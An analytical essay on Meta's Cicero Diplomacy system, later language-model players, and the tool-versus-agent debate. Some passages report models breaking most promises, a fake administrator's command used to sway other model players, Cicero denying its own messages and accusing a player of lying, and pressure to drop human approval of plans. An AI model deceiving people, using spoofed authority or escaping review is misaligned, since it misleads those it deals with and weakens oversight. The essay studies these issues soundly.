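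A planner can also find moves that people rarely consider. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, a Diplomacy expert who helped develop Cicero, describes how Diplodocus often played Germany as a naval power early in the game, although Germany traditionally relies on armies. Zijlstra is not a neutral judge of his team's work, but a model that had learned strategy only from human games would have been less likely to choose that opening.

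Suppose a company wants a program to negotiate a work schedule for a team. Nobody can list every possible proposal, no simulator can predict how people will react to three late shifts in a row, and the staff may disagree about what a good schedule is. The method for labelling intents would also be hard to copy. It worked because Diplomacy players discuss orders that have a fixed notation and then submit orders in that notation, which gives a record that most negotiations don't leave.

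Language models might supply some of the missing parts. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) belongs to research in which a language model writes a game's rules as a program that a planner could use as its simulator. This approach still requires rules that someone can state.

The language model could also predict the results itself. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tests this in Diplomacy. The researchers took 504 turns from recorded games and changed one player's orders in various ways, for instance by making all the units hold. They compared the model's prediction of how the board would change with the game engine's result. Models fine-tuned (trained further) for the task became much more accurate when they also received the other players' orders. Models that were only prompted showed no comparable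 gain.

Making poor use of other players' orders is a serious weakness in a simulator for Diplomacy. Whether Austria takes Bohemia depends on what Italy and Germany order, so a model with this weakness will misjudge the attack.

### Structure or scale?

Three days after Meta's announcement, the scientist and author Gary Marcus and the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in an essay, republished by Communications of the ACM, that Cicero was evidence that AI needs structure as well as learning. They called it "hardly a poster child" for simply building bigger models. Its designers had divided it into specialised modules before any training began, and experts had built or labelled much of its data by hand. Marcus and Davis also saw elements of a neurosymbolic approach, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. For example, Cicero connects messages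 to orders in a formal notation.

Marcus and Davis were less confident that the design would transfer. A person could probably cope with a map of Europe in 1400, or with units that fly, but they guessed that Cicero would need retraining almost from scratch. They contrasted it with AlphaZero, which learned Go entirely through self-play and could move to a larger board with little new human work. They wrote that Cicero would need people to play another 125,000 games first. That number is probably too high, since only about 40,000 of the original games had messages and the team did not establish how few would be enough. But Cicero did depend on records of human games, and much of the structure that Marcus and Davis admired was specific to Diplomacy.

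The forum discussion *Meta AI announces Cicero* contains the opposite forecast, that someone would get the same result from a more general model, without the special parts, "in the next year or two". A commenter who wrote the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* defended a similar view. He pointed out that he had predicted in 2020 that success at Diplomacy with language would soon follow success at the version without it. He also noted that Cicero used amounts of data and computing power that would have been exceptional a few years earlier. He argued that hand-built additions can put a system ahead for a while, but that larger and often simpler systems then overtake it.

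He doubted that Cicero's modules mattered much, because the filters removed only 15.5% of messages. That figure understates the filters' role, since the nonsense classifiers alone rejected more than half of Cicero's messages in the league. The simulated games support his doubt better, because removing the intents and filters there did not lower Cicero's score.

Another participant, who worked on AI safety, replied that either theory could explain Cicero after the fact. He was right, because the system relied heavily on both learning and engineering. The forecast is easier to test because it can be compared with what happened next.

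### Strategists outside the language model

Some later systems kept Cicero's division of labour. Researchers have steered language models with game-theoretic solvers, which compute strategies from a formal description of a game. Others gave a separate strategy module to agents that play Werewolf, a party game in which players with hidden roles accuse and deceive one another. These systems' results do not show how well they would play Diplomacy, because the games and opponents were different.

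*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains a single model to negotiate, so that the strategy becomes part of the model. The earlier systems it describes used a language model as an interface for a separate planner. The new method removes that planner, but training still requires a result that a program can check and score. A company with no agreed measure of a good work schedule would therefore have trouble with this method too.

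### A language model taught by a planner

The closest comparison with Cicero comes from no-press Diplomacy. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, trained Llama 3 8B, a general language model with about three times as many parameters as Cicero's dialogue model, to choose orders. It chooses for one unit at a time and takes the orders it has already chosen into account. For a player with n units and a board position s, the probability of a whole action is

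π(a₁, …, aₙ | s) = Πₖ π(aₖ | s, a₁, …, aₖ₋₁).

With ten units and 26 possible orders for each, there are about 140 trillion combinations. DipLLM makes only ten choices, each from a short list of candidate orders in its prompt.

To produce the training data, Xu and colleagues had DipNet, the earlier program that imitated human players, play games. They then ran piKL on the positions, with DipNet as the anchor policy, to estimate the value of different actions. Training adjusted the language model to maximise the average of

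exp(Qₖ) · log π(aₖ | s, a₁, …, aₖ₋₁),

where Qₖ reflects both the expected score and closeness to the anchor policy. The first factor gives more weight to the orders that piKL valued highly.

Both the unit-by-unit method and the training were necessary. Against six copies of DipNet, the language model scored 0.2% when it chose all its orders at once without extra training. Training alone raised this to 0.8%, and choosing orders unit by unit without the training raised it to 9.9%. With both, the model scored 29.4%, about twice an even share among seven players.

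Xu and colleagues then ran games between several programs, with one copy of a program against six of another. DipLLM averaged 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%, while three older programs scored between 1.8% and 6.6%. The difference between the top two is too large to be chance, but Cicero was much reduced. It had no messages to send or read, and none of the programs searched before moving, so the planner that had chosen Cicero's moves in the league lacked its main method.

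In a separate test, Xu and colleagues let Cicero search and had DipLLM play against six copies of it. They report that DipLLM stayed above an even share however much search they allowed Cicero, while using 10% to 20% of Cicero's time per turn. This is stronger evidence that a language model can choose moves as well as Cicero's planner when players can't talk. The test did not cover the full game, in which the planner also has to predict what people will do after they talk.

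DipLLM also did better with some search of its own. Ten simulated continuations raised its score from 16.7% to 20.2%. The opponent in this test is DipNet in the paper's text but Cicero in the caption to the results. Cicero seems more likely, since DipLLM had scored 29.4% against DipNet without any search.

The claim that DipLLM needed only 1.5% of Cicero's training data is less well supported. Xu and colleagues estimated the amount of Cicero's data from its use of graphics processors, because the Cicero team had not given a figure. The comparison also leaves out the text used to pretrain Llama and the human games used to train DipNet.

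DipLLM partly supports both sides. During play, a language model chooses moves without a separate planner, as forecast on the forum. But a planner produced the values the model learned from, and Xu and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation. In early 2025, general ability did not make up for a lack of that training. In games among four models, DipLLM scored 60.7%, compared with 16.3% for OpenAI's o3-mini, 14.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.7% for GPT-4o.

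### Unmodified models in the full game

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) reports a test closer to the forecast. Its harness, a program that connects a language model to the game, lets models with no Diplomacy training play the full-press version. The same model negotiates, keeps a private diary and writes the orders.

The harness still lists the legal moves for the model, finds the nearest enemy units and the nearest supply centres that the model's power does not control, and works out the shortest paths to them. If the model gives an invalid answer, the harness prompts it again and eventually substitutes a hold. Duffy and colleagues did without Cicero's special training, but they kept a game engine and added tactical aids written for Diplomacy.

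For the main comparison, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Games could run until 1925, with three rounds of negotiation per turn. The score is the number of years a power survives plus its number of supply centres, with a bonus for an early win. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, just ahead of Kimi-K2 with 40.6, and the smallest model, Gemma 3 12B, came last with 29.4. Years seem to count from 1900, so a power that lasted until 1925 would get 25 points for surviving. Gemma's score would then correspond to about four centres, one more than France has at the start.

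These scores cannot be converted into Cicero's, which depend on how the other six players divide the board. The opponents were also weak. Duffy and colleagues found that small models often left their units where they were. Mistral-Small did so with 58.9% of its orders before the researchers rewrote the prompt. The most forceful version, which included the line "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE", reduced that share to 24.1%. With the same prompt, Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France instead of three. Some of the strategy therefore came from the people who wrote the prompts, although the main comparison used plainer ones.

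Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, even with the legal moves in the prompt. *Age of LLM* (2026) found a related problem with newer models in another strategy game, where players cannot see the whole map. About 58% of illegal actions came from mistakes about what was hidden or the current state of the game. Keeping track of the board is easier in Diplomacy, where everything is visible, but a language-model planner still has to work out the position correctly from text each turn.

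Conversation can also change a language model's plans in ways that Cicero's planner was built to resist. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other power treated Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over. Mistral-Small played the other six powers, and its attitude toward Turkey improved in 11% of attempts that used lies and 31% of those that used a fake administrator's command to obey Turkey. Mistral-Small is a small model, however, and a friendlier attitude does not necessarily lead to different orders.

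Nothing in the harness ties a model's messages to its orders. Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge promises in eight games for each of four models, and found that the models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises. Cicero's rate of 0.8% in later games with people is not comparable because it covers all messages, not only promises. The models broke 66% to 76% of their promises of support. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models break the promises that would restrict them most. Incompetence may explain the higher rate just as well, since the researchers also report that the models' support orders were often invalid.

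Such a system is cheap to try. A game with a 24-billion-parameter model costs about $1, and the full set of 20 games with o3 cost about $250. Most of the expense is in the language model, which others have already trained for other purposes.

### Still no comparable match

The forecast was right that a general model would be able to play the full game without Cicero's training and filters, although Duffy and colleagues published their harness almost three years later rather than the predicted one or two. It is still unclear whether such a model plays as well as Cicero. Duffy and colleagues did not test the models in their harness against Cicero or people, and they leave human opponents to future work. DipLLM played against Cicero, but only in the version of the game without negotiation.

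Other tests do not fill the gap. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) has a single model play France, without negotiation, against six powers that never move. It also runs games with two to five agents. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares how people and language models negotiate, not which of them would win.

A fair comparison would put a current language model and the complete Cicero in separate seats among the same human players, with the same time to negotiate and the same scoring rule. Since researchers can obtain Cicero's code and models, the main obstacle is probably finding enough people to play.

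## How Cicero was read in the tool-versus-agent debate

Cicero's planner chose the moves and its language model wrote the messages. Readers could therefore see it as a language model turned into part of an agent, or as a game-playing agent that used a language model as a tool. In Karnofsky's terms, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, but a tool reports the result to a person and an agent carries it out. Few of the people who discussed Cicero in late 2022 described it in these terms.

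### Alarm, indifference and a few claims about agency

Much of the alarm was about the choice of game. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson posted sarcastically that there was nothing to see, just an AI system learning to plan world conquest and betray people. In the forum discussion of Meta's announcement, Gwern Branwen ranked the project among the worse things to research because he saw few realistic benefits. A commenter on Mowshowitz's analysis called Cicero the most depressing AI news they could remember and objected to Meta's pride in a system that cooperates in order to destroy others. These complaints are about Meta's judgement and would apply equally whether Cicero was a tool or an agent.

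In an essay in Communications of the ACM, Marcus and Davis mention a friend who asked, perhaps half seriously, whether Meta had built an AI that could manipulate people in pursuit of world domination. They answered that a system's implications are hard to discuss without first looking at its architecture.

Others saw little to worry about. One commenter compared Cicero's betrayals to the way computer opponents in the strategy game Civilization sometimes attack despite a peace treaty. Mowshowitz wrote that his views had barely changed overall, because the surprises cancelled out. Conversation was easier than he had expected, but the planner's strategy looked poor to him. One of Cicero's authors then pointed out that the planning engine had won a no-press tournament, and Mowshowitz conceded that his standard for tactics might have been unfair.

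The clearest remark about tools and agents came in a reply to Mowshowitz's post. Its writer thought that lay people could easily see GPT-3, the translator DeepL and the image generator DALL-E as tools, but that Cicero would feel more agentic to them. This is plausible, because GPT-3 produces text when someone types a prompt, while Cicero started conversations, asked for favours and moved armies. But the remark is about impressions, and it doesn't settle whether the language model inside Cicero was any more agentic than GPT-3.

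### Did a tool become an agent?

Gwern's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argued that people would turn tools into agents because agents perform better. His comments on Cicero were mostly about scaling, deception and whether the research was wise, so readers have to apply the essay to Cicero themselves. It seems to fit closely, because the team took a model that predicted text and steered it with a planner that pursues a score. Meta presented Cicero as a combination of strategic reasoning, as in AlphaGo, and language processing, as in GPT-3.

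Part of Gwern's argument is economic. A person who must approve each step slows the system down. If the person accounts for a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Cicero takes 20 seconds to produce a message and a reviewer takes another 20 to approve it. The reviewer accounts for half the time, so even an instantaneous Cicero could only double its rate of messages. The review delay would be a serious handicap when Cicero has six conversations to hold in five minutes.

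This explains why someone who wanted to win at fast Diplomacy would leave out the reviewer. It is a weaker explanation of why Cicero was an agent, because no tool version had competed with it and lost. The team had set out to build a Diplomacy player, which has to submit orders.

Noam Brown, one of Cicero's developers, told the podcast No Priors in early 2023 that AI systems could probably already haggle over the price of a product better than people in many situations. One of the hosts replied that several people had written to say they were building such agents. Their messages show commercial interest in these agents, but not that the agents worked.

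Gwern also argues that agents learn better, because a system that can act can choose what data to collect and where to use computing power. Cicero's planner fits this argument fairly well. Its value function learned from simulated games in which programs chose their own moves, and this raised its score. The dialogue model learned only from fixed records, and neither the success of its messages nor the result of a game changed it.

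Gwern's essay gives a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose not to act when acting doesn't help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps. Cicero didn't have enough data to learn this for its messages, because it trained in games where nobody talked. So the planner benefited from learning as an agent, while the language model remained the sort of predictor that Gwern classes as a tool.

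### A voice for a board-game engine

The AI safety researcher who had argued with Gwern about scaling wrote in the same thread that Cicero could be seen as a superhuman board-game engine with a voice synthesizer, though he admitted that this might play down the achievement. On this view, the language model remained a tool, and only the narrow planner had a goal. The planner's published objective combines the expected score with a small preference for moves that people would play, and includes nothing about the world outside the game.

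The comparison to a voice synthesizer is right about the main decisions, since the dialogue model did not choose whom to attack or which orders to ask for. But a voice synthesizer reads out a finished text, while the dialogue model had to supply much of the content itself. Brown told No Priors about a player who was nervous about Cicero's units near his border. Cicero was planning to move the other way, and the dialogue model wrote that it understood his worry and promised not to attack. The planner had supplied only the orders, so the sympathy and the promise came from the dialogue model. Brown found the result "honestly kind of scary".

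The engine depended on language because its anchor policies came from a second language model that read Cicero's conversations. The league results don't support calling Cicero "superhuman."

Cicero's goal was narrow because its simulator and scoring rule covered only Diplomacy. The same kind of dialogue model could generate messages for a planner with a different goal. The safety researcher saw this as an opportunity as well as a risk. He thought that components that could explain a system's intended moves fairly honestly could be useful if developers combined them with something other than an engine built to win.

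A later reply to Gwern's essay argues that AI in general will have a similar division of labour, in which very large models trained to predict static data do most of the intellectual work and agents use them. Cicero is a poor example of this because its planner seems to have contributed more to its success than its language model did.

### A specialised system

The commenter LawrenceC thought that Cicero was "not much of an update on AI capabilities". He argued that the team had built a complicated system for one game rather than turning a language model into a general agent that could also play Diplomacy. He took the result as slight evidence that small language models were more capable, and Diplomacy easier, than he had thought.

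Another participant replied that Cicero should still surprise anyone who believed that narrow systems cannot add up to something more general. The participant argued that several models can compensate for each other's weaknesses, with a language model connecting them. LawrenceC answered that much academic work in robotics already combines several techniques to solve a single task. He thought that people chaining calls to GPT-3 to make more general agents provided better evidence.

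The thread also compared Cicero with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy in 2025. He had imagined a larger system that included a giant pre-trained model, with the whole system trained further to be good at tasks "in a sort of agentic way". Cicero reached a similar level about three years early, but it used small models that the team had trained separately and joined by hand, so its success is weak evidence on whether the method he described would work.

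LawrenceC was probably right about general agents. The language models that later played the full game of Diplomacy without special training used neither Cicero's planner nor its filters. But a specialised system can still be an agent, because Karnofsky's definition depends only on whether the system carries out the action it has calculated.

### Plans that someone could read first

Brown later described Cicero's design as an advantage for safety in a June 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He called Cicero "a very controllable system" because the team had conditioned it on concrete actions that people could interpret. Bakhtin and colleagues had used similar language in 2022, describing a "controllable dialogue module". Brown recalled that much of the AI safety community had been happy with the work and that many researchers had told him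 it might be a good way to make such systems safe.

The forum discussions of 2022 give only limited support to his recollection. The safety researcher quoted above did say he preferred systems made of separate parts with legible connections, because they are usually easier to test and interpret. But he also worried about Cicero's uses and called the system another wake-up call for regulation.

The argument is sound but limited. Suppose Cicero plays Austria and plans to move an army from Bohemia to Munich, a German supply centre. That order exists in a fixed notation before the dialogue model writes anything. A person or a simple program could read it, recognise an attack on Germany and stop the system before it sends a message. A language model that goes straight from a conversation to a reply produces no order to check. If it writes out a plan first, the plan may not determine what it does.

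Cicero's filters checked whether a message made sense, fitted the plan or would lose Cicero points, but not whether the plan itself was acceptable, even though the plan was readable. An order to attack a trusting ally is as readable as an order for an honest joint attack, and the planner would choose either if it scored well. To forbid betrayals, a checker would also need to identify Cicero's promises, which were in ordinary English. The parser that Wongkamjan and colleagues later built to extract them still made many mistakes.

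Cicero's dialogue model sometimes strayed from its instructions, so a harmless plan did not guarantee a harmless message. Brown told Latent Space that Cicero occasionally denied having sent an earlier message when a player referred to it. When the player pointed out that the message was still in the chat, Cicero accused the player of lying. Checking the planned orders could not have caught this, because an intent contains no record of earlier messages.

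Gwern objected in the forum thread that honesty, like security, is a property of a whole system, and that honest parts can combine into a deceptive one. He suggested that Cicero might have learned to favour statements that would later give it a chance to betray someone. Cicero learned the value of positions from simulated games that contained no messages, which largely rules this out. But his general point holds, because Cicero could mislead an ally by changing its plan.

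Mowshowitz pointed out that Cicero's design could also be a competitive weakness. An opponent who knows that Cicero does not mislead on purpose can ask about its plans every turn and exploit the answers. Developers who care most about winning therefore have a reason to let its messages depart from its plans. Gwern's essay describes the same kind of pressure to relax human approval.

It is also uncertain how long developers will keep separate planners. The safety researcher wanted more work on systems with legible parts. Gwern replied that people can always add restraints to a system of a given size, but a larger system soon makes those restraints irrelevant. Brown has since moved towards Gwern's view. In the Latent Space interview, he expected many structures that developers build around models to be "washed away by scale", and he had come to think that capable models learn to understand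 other agents without a separate component. If he is right, a readable plan will have to come from the language model itself, and developers will need a way to ensure the model follows it.

### Removing one part at a time

A way to test the competing descriptions is to remove Cicero's parts in turn and apply Karnofsky's definitions to what remains.

| Version | Calculates the best action? | Carries it out? | Result |
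|---|---|---|---|
| Complete Cicero | Yes | Yes | Agent |
| Dialogue model alone | No | No, it only writes text | Neither |
| Imitation agent, with dialogue but no planner | No, it predicts human orders | It submits the predicted orders | Neither, strictly |
| Planner without the dialogue model | Yes | Yes | Agent |
| Both parts, with a person deciding | Yes | No | Tool |

Without the planner, the dialogue model has no orders to base its messages on and no way to choose any. It can still write like a Diplomacy player, but it does not calculate which action would maximise anything, so it fits neither of Karnofsky's categories.

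The imitation agent from the team's simulations is a harder case. It sent messages and submitted orders, but it chose both by predicting what strong human players would do, and it did badly against copies of Cicero. On the podcast No Priors, Brown described a similar weakness in the Go program AlphaGo, which played well below the best humans without its search.

Still, the imitation agent's moves would often look purposeful, because the people it imitated were trying to win. Gwern makes a related point about GPT-3, which could imitate agents well although it had only learned to predict text. An opponent of the imitation agent might reasonably call it an agent, even though it does not meet the strict definition.

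If the dialogue model is removed instead, the planner still calculates and submits an action, so the system counts as an agent even though it cannot speak. It also plays worse, at least against the imitation agents in the team's simulations.

Gu and colleagues built the last version in the table by turning Cicero into an adviser. It suggested orders and messages, and a person decided whether to use them. By Karnofsky's definition that made it a tool, although it had the same planner and language model as the league version. The league version was an agent because it was allowed to submit orders and send messages without asking anyone.

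This supports Karnofsky's claim that programmers can choose the tool version when the calculation is a separate step. It also exposes a gap in his case for tools. He argued that a tool has no reason to deceive its user, but a tool can still help its user mislead someone else. When Cicero acted as an adviser, the messages it suggested were meant for the user's opponents.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

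Some of the dispute disappears once people define "agent". The forum post *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* considers defining an agent as something with its own goals and a tool as something whose goals come from someone else. It then raises the question of how a tool ordered to pursue a goal would differ, as a machine, from an agent programmed with the same goal. Cicero's goal came from its developers and the rules of a league, so it would be a tool under this definition and an agent under Karnofsky's, although it would play the same way under both.

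People disagree over whether Cicero's language model "became" an agent largely because those who say it did are usually describing the whole system, while those who say it remained a tool are describing one component. Both groups can agree about which part chose the orders and which part wrote the messages.

Other disagreements can be settled. For example, one participant in the forum thread believed that Cicero's promise to keep a region empty was just a phrase that successful players use, unconnected to its planned moves. Another corrected this by explaining how the team had trained the dialogue model on intents.

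Gwern's prediction is also a factual claim, and Cicero could help test it. Researchers could enter the complete system in the same games as people who receive its advice, with the same time limits, and compare the scores. The adviser experiment measured how much advice helped the players, so it does not show how much performance is lost when a person makes the final decision.

The value of readable plans is harder to test outside games. An agent that negotiates a salary or a contract has no equivalent of Diplomacy's fixed notation for orders, so its developers would have to decide what a plan must contain before a person could usefully approve it.
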